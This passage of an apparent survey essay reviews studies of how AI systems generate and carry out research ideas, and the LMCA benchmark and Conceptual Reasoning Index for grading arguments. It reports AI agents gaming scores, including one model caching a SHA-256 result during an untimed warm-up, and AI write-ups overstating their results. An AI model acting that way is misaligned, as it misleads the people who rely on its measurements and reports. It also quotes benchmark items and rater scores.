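| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas for novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The ideas that the program ranked highest also scored higher for excitement, but that difference was not significant when each idea counted as one observation. These ideas had about the same overall scores as the human ideas.

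The comparison somewhat favored the AI. Its ideas were the best of thousands, while 37 of the 49 people came up with an idea for the study. On average, they ranked that idea in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was roughly typical for them.

Individual reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and had one half pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with this sorting 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS 2021 agreed 66% of the time. The averages in the table are therefore more reliable than any single reviewer's verdict.

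Reviewers mostly rewarded ideas that sounded new and exciting. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. A study of this kind measures what experts think of a proposal when they read it, so it can't show whether the proposal would work.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas?

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers turn some of these ideas into finished projects. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or Claude had written it. Nineteen of the ideas were human and 24 were AI-generated. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. Each then submitted the code and a short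 paper, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

| Average score | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

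The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but the difference was not significant when each project counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

Si and colleagues tested several explanations for why the AI ideas' scores fell more. The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each, whether it came from an AI or a person, so the number of changes doesn't explain the difference. Six AI ideas did lose something valuable, because the studies with human raters they called for were too expensive and the researchers used automatic evaluations instead. A reviewer of one of these proposals had been excited about its planned study with native speakers of different languages, and a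 reviewer of the finished paper complained that it had no manual evaluation. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more when Si and colleagues left these six out.

Reviewers found little sign of careless work on the AI ideas, which is another possible explanation. They judged both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals and gave the code of both groups the same average score.

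Si and colleagues attribute the drop in the AI ideas' scores mainly to a change in what reviewers looked at. Reviewers of proposals often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded, while reviewers of finished projects could see whether they had, and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measures of success. This surely matters, but it can't fully explain the drop, because the human ideas faced the same stricter review and mostly kept their scores. The AI proposals must also have had more weaknesses than the human ones that were hard to see on paper, or their first scores were unusually high by chance.

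Luck probably explains some of this difference. The AI ideas in this study started with an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the earlier study, while the human ideas started slightly below their earlier average. Ideas with unusually high scores tend to get lower ones from new reviewers, even if nobody learns anything new about them. If the earlier study's averages are a better starting point, the AI ideas still lost substantially more than the human ideas on effectiveness, but the difference was about one point instead of 1.8.

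Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Reviewers of the proposals therefore had little success predicting which projects would turn out well.

Newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may write better proposals, but the difficulty of judging a proposal from its text does not depend on the model. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In ten of the pairs, a judge reading only the final text preferred the untested version, and access to the literature did not prevent this.

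A conceptual contribution can disappoint in the same way. A definition of agency may look promising in a proposal and show its problems only when somebody applies it to bacteria, companies and chess programs. An evaluator can't run an experiment on such a definition, but she can have someone use it for a few weeks before she scores it.

### Were the AI ideas original?

The reviewers in the 2024 study scored novelty, and many looked for earlier work. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to justify their doubts. But they had about half an hour for each idea, and nobody had asked them to check for copying.

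In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to search for its source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' program, four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a score of 4 meant that much of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

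The experts gave 18 of the documents (36%) a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24% of all the documents). Some of the other authors did not answer.

One confirmed case was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example that Si and colleagues had published. It proposed estimating how sure a language model is of its answer by asking it the same question several times and measuring how similar the answers are. A 2023 paper had described the same method. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of the similarity between each pair of answers. A reader comparing the two descriptions can match them part by part, but the new name made the method look new to readers who weren't thinking of the earlier paper.

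Software was little help in finding such sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 480 disguised copies of known papers. Finding the right paper was evidently harder than comparing the two texts. GPT-4o recognised the match 89% of the time when it received a copy together with its source, but it succeeded in only 68.5% of cases when it had to find the source with a search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 51% of cases on the search task. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, detected none of the 36 copies they submitted.

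This design can detect borrowing that ordinary reviewers miss, but it can't show that AI systems borrow more than people do, because the experts did not examine any human proposals. People also reinvent old methods under new names. The instruction to presume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. Those authors were also biased, since most researchers would like to find that others are using their work.

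For conceptual questions, the search would be even harder. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists may draw the same distinction in different words, so an expert in one field may not recognise it. But originality matters less if the aim is to clarify a subject. A researcher who has confused two senses of "agent" benefits from learning the difference, even if a philosopher explained it fifty years ago. The assistant should still name the philosopher, because the researcher would want to read the objections raised since.

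### Scientists judge hypotheses about their own puzzles

The studies by Si and colleagues and by Gupta and Pruthi covered a narrow field. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. Twenty-six other models and AI research tools then received only the puzzle and the background facts, and proposed their own hypotheses.

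Bao and colleagues sent the scientists who wrote each paper five of these proposals, chosen to differ from one another. They asked them to rate each proposal for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true, and their willingness to adopt it. Usable answers came from 6,749 scientists, about one for every 18 papers. Those who answered were similar to the rest in field, seniority and other recorded characteristics, though they may have differed in how much they liked AI.

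Nineteen of the models answered without a separate reasoning stage, and their hypotheses about the same puzzle were very similar. The five models that reasoned before answering proposed a wider range, and their size did not fully explain the difference. This is a reason to be careful with the results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason before answering.

All 26 models proposed null hypotheses less often than people did. A null hypothesis is a claim that there is no effect or no difference, for example that a drug does not shorten an illness. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this tendency from the scientific literature, because researchers publish failures less often than successes. A similar tendency to avoid negative answers would be a serious fault in conceptual work, where the most useful reply is sometimes that a question rests on a mistake or that two rival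 definitions are compatible. Nobody has tested whether models that propose fewer null hypotheses also avoid such replies.

The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and feasible but less novel. In deciding whether to adopt a hypothesis, they gave its probability of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty. In the study by Si and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers' overall scores had followed novelty and excitement. People may use different standards when they praise an idea than when they consider spending their own time on it.

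The scientists' preference for familiar hypotheses may have reflected good judgment. They had worked on these puzzles for a long time, so a hypothesis close to theirs may well have been more likely to be true. But few of the hypotheses had been tested, so the study can't show whether the scientists were judging well or were attached to their own views. The problem would be worse for a conceptual question, because a new framework often implies that the existing ones address the wrong question, and the people best qualified to judge it are usually those who built the existing ones.

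AI hypotheses in the social sciences received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do badly where scholars disagree about how to interpret their subject, because there is no consensus to imitate. If they are right, conceptual questions should be even harder for models. However, the scientists rated only AI hypotheses, and social scientists might have been just as hard on their colleagues' hypotheses.

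Bao and colleagues also looked for wider effects in 39 million papers from medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts without a null result had been falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and rose afterwards. They attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years, so this is much weaker evidence than the ratings.

### Can AI systems match a hidden human result?

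An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by measuring what an idea achieves instead of judging how it sounds. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that does this, InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The test used a human invention that the AI systems had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which is a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The systems had to find a technique that improved performance as much as this one did, but it did not have to be the same technique.

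The AI systems failed to match the human method, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For instance, if the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised it to 43 and Claude Fable 5 to 40.4. The systems' write-ups also overstated their results, which would have misled readers who did not check the measurements.

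The human method is a demanding standard because it was a success that its inventors chose to publish. Most researchers who spend a few days or weeks trying to improve a training method do not produce anything as good. Owen and Bye's comparison shows that the systems fell short of one good human result, but not how they compare with a typical researcher who has the same time and budget. A single method may also happen to suit a particular model well or badly.

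Tests of this kind go out of date quickly. Two newer models did better on the task but still did not fully solve it. Their results are harder to interpret because the models had already been exposed to the human method, and a model exposed to the answer may only need to reproduce it. Historical hold-out tests, which hide everything written after a certain date, have the same problem.

### Do AI systems answer open research questions?

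A gain can be measured only after someone has decided what to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted their test to include that decision. They took the main questions from two good papers that were finished but not yet published, gave each question to an AI agent, and asked one of the original paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation.

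One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect that new data no longer resemble the old. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web and get reviews from AI tools.

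Both reviewers rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables received a 1. But the agents handled the engineering without help, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck. The reviewers also liked the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

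The trouble began when the first tests of those hypotheses gave bad results. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches and gave up all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It had more than a hundred hours left and spent them on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion a "huge leap". The agent in the other project had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

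Both agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as similarly important. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ...". The agents did not misreport their results in the final papers, but the revisions that made the papers more accurate also made them less useful. An assistant could easily do the same to a definition, adding an exception for each counterexample until nobody can refute it, by which point it may no longer explain anything.

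Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent used realistic data, which was an improvement, but it made no original contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little money to test the one it chose.

A shadow evaluation can detect faults that a score would not show, such as a poor choice of data or an unjustified conclusion. The reviewers had worked on the same questions for months, so they could judge the papers far better than most peer reviewers. But they were also co-authors of the evaluation, knew an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the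 test and interpreted its results. They released the reviews and other records so that people with different views could check them.

Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days, so the study doesn't show that a person would have done better. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Still, they left more than half of their model budgets unspent, so a lack of resources is unlikely to be the main explanation for their failures. The team plans to repeat such evaluations regularly, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the study.

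### How often do AI systems invent a method?

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on far more tasks, but each had a clear measure of success. They used the 36 tasks in *AutoLab* (2026), a collection of long engineering and research problems. In each task, the model received a working but deliberately poor solution, such as a slow program, and had 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A program then scored the result against the starting point and an expert's solution.

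The models did well at this. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weaker models found solutions that were nearly as good, but less reliably.

To see where the improvements came from, Li and colleagues collected 252 solutions, taking the best of each model's three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into eight categories, and people then checked every solution it had labelled as a new approach. The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Only three solutions, or 1.2%, were new approaches. Another 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring.

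In a separate experiment in the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited a loophole when asked to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It wrote a program that stored the fingerprint during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed run. This raised the score a lot without making the calculation any faster.

Even the three new approaches used existing techniques. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving, shifting the parts accordingly, and correcting the remaining errors. None of these steps was new, but the standard solutions to the task did not combine them this way. A lot of human invention also combines known steps in new ways.

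The figure of 1.2% probably understates how inventive the models were. Li and colleagues kept only the best-scoring solutions, so a new method that scored slightly worse than a well-tuned old one would have been left out. People checked only the solutions that Claude had labeled new, so they would not have found any that it missed. The tasks also rewarded high scores, and known techniques are a sensible place to start when the goal is a fast program. Nobody classified human engineers' solutions in the same way, so there is no human rate for comparison. The study shows where improvements came from when the models were optimizing for a score, but not whether they could have invented more if asked to.

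Newer models have shown a similar pattern. The company Prime Intellect had several of them try to speed up the training of a small language model without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. But the models differed a lot in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out, and how well they interpreted noisy results. Claude Fable 5 was among the strongest, although it scored only 2% on Epoch AI's test. That low score may be partly because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention.

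The failures seen in mid-2026 may not last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimate that the length of the tasks models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long a skilled person would need, and their tasks are largely software. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models match or beat most of the skilled people METR tested. Progress on these tasks does not guarantee progress in choosing good questions or recognising a bad line of research.

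### Would AI systems do better or worse on conceptual questions?

None of these studies tested a conceptual question, and there are reasons to expect results in either direction.

The main reason for pessimism is that AI agents rely heavily on feedback. Across the 17 models that *AutoLab* tested, the best predictor of success was how persistently a model measured its results, revised its work and used what it had learned, rather than how good its first attempt was. On a conceptual question, an agent has no measurements to guide its revisions. It can still get criticism, but in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that received criticism instead of a score mostly added caveats.

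Expert approval could provide a kind of score, but training on it would bring back the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, where the surviving errors are the ones people miss. A loophole in a timing program is easy to recognise once somebody reads the code, but a definition that merely appeals to a panel of philosophers may look just like a good one.

There is also reason for optimism, because many of the faults that reviewers found in AI projects, such as small samples, unrealistic data and missing comparisons, were experimental and would not arise in a conceptual argument. The agents did best at the start of a project, when they read the literature and suggested hypotheses that experts found reasonable. Someone who is confused about a subject may mostly want a good list of suggestions from an assistant, because she can pursue them herself. All of these agents worked largely alone, so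 the studies provide little evidence about what a capable researcher could do with the same models.

Choosing the question is the part of empirical research closest to conceptual work, and it has received little study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions within a broad area and wrote five papers about them. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody compared these reviews with human reviewers' decisions, so the marks are only a rough guide. In earlier trials of the system, the kind of research it produced changed with the one or two sentences people had written to describe the area. Whoever wrote those sentences may therefore be partly responsible for the questions.

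## Can arguments be graded when their conclusions cannot?

Measurement can't settle a conceptual question, but people who disagree about the answer may still agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. Cooper and colleagues used this idea to build a dataset they now call Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). It contains position texts, which each make or defend a claim, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. To test a language model, they ask it to rate the same critiques and compare its ratings with the experts'.

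The 2025 paper's results all come from a dataset of 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The positions come from books, blogs, students' philosophy essays and other sources, on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version, and people wrote the rest.

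### Two objections to utilitarianism

Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. No experiment can show whether this is true. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob raises two objections.

Bob's first objection is that consequences are not the only thing that matters. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would refuse to push one person in front of it to save five, although the numbers are the same. His second objection is that if the universe contains infinitely many happy people, helping one more leaves total happiness infinite, so the theory does not seem to imply that helping is better than doing nothing.

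Alice and Bob can agree that both objections are sensible if Alice has not mentioned either problem. They can also agree that the objection about consequences is more central, because it attacks the theory's basic idea, but that it will always depend on intuitions Alice may not share. The objection about infinity, they can agree, is less central but easier to make watertight.

Context can change these verdicts. If Alice says that she is considering only a finite number of people, an objection about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant. If she has already explained why she accepts some counterintuitive results, Bob has to do more than mention the trolley case. Cooper and colleagues therefore claim that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, especially when the text being criticized shows what its author has already considered.

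Missing context makes critiques hard to grade in practice. One position in the dataset is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act is bad only if it is bad for some particular person. On this view, the selected child has no complaint, because without the selection a different child would have been born. Many people find the view compelling at first, but it has very strange consequences. Raters had to decide whether to score the critique on its first impression or in light of philosophers' objections to the view. They tried to strike a balance but did not always agree on where it lay.

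### What the raters score

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | the share of the critique's statements that are true, including irrelevant ones |
| Clarity | how precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
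| Dead weight | the share of the text that contributes nothing, such as a complaint about "nuanced complexities" that names none |
| Single issue | whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | how good the critique is, all things considered |

A critique's centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings. Suppose a position says that X is 50% likely, that Y is independently 50% likely, and that Z follows from either. Z is then 75% likely. If X were false, Z would be only 50% likely, a third less, so a critique that attacks X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 1/6, the fraction by which the critique should reduce a reader's confidence in Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

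Raters start from this product and adjust it to reach the overall score. They might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6 for its insight, or give a complete refutation only 0.5 if it is unclear and full of errors.

Many of the rubric's rules settle what counts as the context. Raters read a position fairly literally. If the position is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the reply that the first system elects more extreme candidates has a centrality of 0, because the position isn't that the system is better overall. Appeals to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this", add no strength. If a position is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. Some of these rules are debatable, since a beginner could reasonably treat the opinion of most philosophers as evidence, but raters who follow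 them are at least answering the same question.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Philosophers often say that no set of purely factual premises implies a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and the position claims that both premises merely describe facts, about what someone believes and whether her beliefs are true.

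One critique mistakenly replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that a neighbour believes in God. Another critique locates the "ought" in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. This implies that if she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

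Three raters scored both critiques. Emery Cooper, who did most of the rating for the whole dataset, gave the mistaken critique 0 overall and the better one 1. Caspar Oesterheld gave them 0 and 0.95, and Chi Nguyen gave them 0.05 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9. It noted that the first premise describes a belief, but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what the belief is about. According to Cooper and colleagues, this was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, but of a fairly typical kind, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thinking. They found that examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

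### Two scoring functions

The paper uses two measures of how far a model's ratings are from an expert's. The first is a weighted loss, where 0 means perfect agreement. In the formula, Δ stands for the absolute difference between the expert's score and the model's:

loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

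If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the formula changes to 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.5 Δ(clarity), because the other ratings mean little if the expert can't understand the critique.

For Claude Opus 4's rating of the mistaken critique, the sum is:

| | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
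| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

This is about three times the model's average loss of 0.242. Oesterheld's ratings of the same critique have a loss of only 0.02 against Cooper's, because the two differ only on correctness, which he rated 0.2. Cooper's 0 for correctness looks too harsh, because the critique also says, like the critique with top marks, that the argument is valid and that it fails to get from "is" to "ought". But even if she had given 0.5, the model's loss would have been 0.68.

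The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't tell which of the two is low. For example, one position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance and B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think about strategy. Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave 0.34 and 0.94. Their products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, even though their separate scores differ a lot.

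A weakness of the weighted loss is that a model can lower it without understanding anything, by guessing how good critiques usually are and giving nearly every critique that score. When measured by squared error, another common measure, only a few of the leading models do better than always answering with the dataset's average score, which is a bit over 0.3.

The second measure avoids this by looking only at the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. Suppose the expert scores two critiques r_i and r_j, and prefers the first. Then the loss is

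- 0 if the model also prefers the first
- (r_i − r_j) / 2 if the model scores them equally
- r_i − r_j if the model prefers the second.

The final figure is the loss averaged over all pairs for a position, and then over all positions. If the expert's scores are 0.45 and 0.43, getting the order wrong adds a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert could easily have reversed them. Preferring the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia to the good one would add a full point. But if Claude Opus 4 had given the good one 0.95, its loss on this pair would have been 0, even though it badly overrated the mistaken one. A ranking can't show whether a model recognises a bad argument when there is nothing better to compare it with.

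On the 255 positions that allowed such comparisons, random ratings had a loss of 0.173. The best model, GPT-5, had a loss of 0.080, and the weakest models were no better than random. More capable models generally did better, which wasn't obvious in advance, because companies also train models to please users and that might make them worse critics. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a loss of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 in a later, smaller test, though on a different selection of critiques.

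Turning on a model's built-in reasoning mode made little difference in the 2025 tests. It improved Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and worsened Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training does not carry over, which fits what Leike reported about fuzzy tasks at Anthropic. These tests did not compare reasoning with no reasoning, because the prompt told every model to think step by step even with the mode off. Claude Opus 4.8 did better when it wrote out its reasoning (a loss of 0.050) than when it answered immediately (0.065).

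### Did the raters agree?

A model's distance from the experts means little without knowing how far the experts are from each other. Three raters' scores can be compared with the first scores that Cooper gave the same critiques:

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's weighted loss | GPT-5's weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

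Each of the experts was closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. But the differences among the experts were about two-thirds to three-quarters as large as GPT-5's difference from Cooper, so the experts were far from interchangeable.

Cooper and colleagues also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth the first 23. They scored the critiques without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements. Afterwards they could change their scores, but they were supposed to do so only because of something about the critique, not just because others disagreed.

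The raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's average loss was 0.169. This comparison slightly favours the human raters, because each rater's own scores make up between a sixth and a quarter of the group's average.

Large disagreements most often arose because raters read a text differently or had different views of how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Raters even disagreed about the main conclusion of a blog post that Oesterheld himself had written. Sometimes a vague critique pointed towards a good objection without quite making it, and raters had to decide how much credit to give. This was a particular problem with critiques by language models, which occasionally contained a correct point followed by a sentence that showed a misunderstanding of it. Large disagreements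 about correctness were usually easy to resolve, because a rater had misjudged what share of the statements were true.

Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three remained. In one of these, raters read the text differently and still found each other's readings implausible.

Another example is a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes her legs at birth. Both live with the same limits, so it seems odd to call only the first free to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, Kastner and Nguyen gave it 0.70, and Oesterheld gave it 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison is.

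The last case was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that people value this choice, so the raters had to decide how far the position already accounted for the objection.

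The case of the missing legs is the most serious challenge to the thesis that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, because people who think that poverty limits freedom will probably find the comparison more convincing. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this link between intuitions and conclusions, but they found that it caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did. They also report that raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique, although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right.

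That is the kind of evidence the thesis needs, but it is a single critique. The thesis also holds that people agree more about arguments than about conclusions, so a proper test would ask the same people to rate both. If the raters already share most of their conclusions, their agreement about arguments is much weaker evidence for the thesis.

The mix of critiques also makes agreement easier, as it does with grant proposals, because LMCA includes many critiques that are plainly bad.

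### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team combined LMCA with two other tests into one score, the Conceptual Reasoning Index. They hope that models with better conceptual reasoning will help people reduce the risks of AI. However, williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that weakness at such reasoning is a large part of why current AI systems are safe.

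LMCA counts for 60% of the index. For the index, the team replaced the two losses with a simpler measure. Epoch AI, which also publishes the results, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation ignores a constant difference, so a model that scored every critique 0.2 higher than the experts would still get 100. Unlike the ranking loss, the correlation can use positions with only one critique.

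ACCoRD counts for 20% of the index and tests whether a model's opinions on conceptual questions are consistent. Suppose one copy of a model puts the probability that insects are conscious at 30%, and another copy puts the probability that they are conscious and feel pain at 40%. At least one answer must be wrong, because two claims cannot be more likely to both be true than either is alone. In other items, the model ranks its preferences. A language model generated nearly 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, but the index uses only the 567 that the team checked by hand.

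A model could pass a consistency test by answering 50% to both questions about insects, or by being consistently wrong. The test therefore works better for catching bad reasoning than for recognising good reasoning. Cooper and colleagues claim only that inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on those questions. That claim is fair, and a major advantage of the test is that nobody needs to know whether insects are conscious to use it.

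DTBench provides the remaining 20%. It has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. The questions cover situations where something accurately predicts the model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked them all.

The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box, which always contains $1,000. If you take only the closed box, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, you can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and either way taking both gives you $1,000 more.

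Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem, but it is clear what the main decision theories recommend. Evidential decision theory judges a choice by what one would expect on learning of it, and recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice brings about, and recommends taking two. DTBench's main questions test skill, and they have an answer key because a question about what a theory recommends has a correct answer. The benchmark has another 130 questions about a model's attitudes, which it keeps separate and does not count towards the index. Good results on the main questions show that a model can reason accurately about difficult concepts, but not that it can make progress on questions without an answer key.

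A score of 0 on the index means random guessing. The highest realistic score is below 100, because the experts' ratings contain noise that no model could predict. The team estimates from the agreement between raters that a model with the best possible judgment would get about 85 on LMCA. With full marks on the other two tests, its total would be

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The best model on 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, with a margin of error of 2.1. Models were close to the maximum on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly, so most of the gap to a perfect score comes from LMCA and ACCoRD. Claude Fable 5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but worse on the index, so general ability does not fully predict how well a model judges arguments. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and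 the team loosely estimated that LMCA would start to become less useful for comparing the best models about a year later.

### One rater and one team

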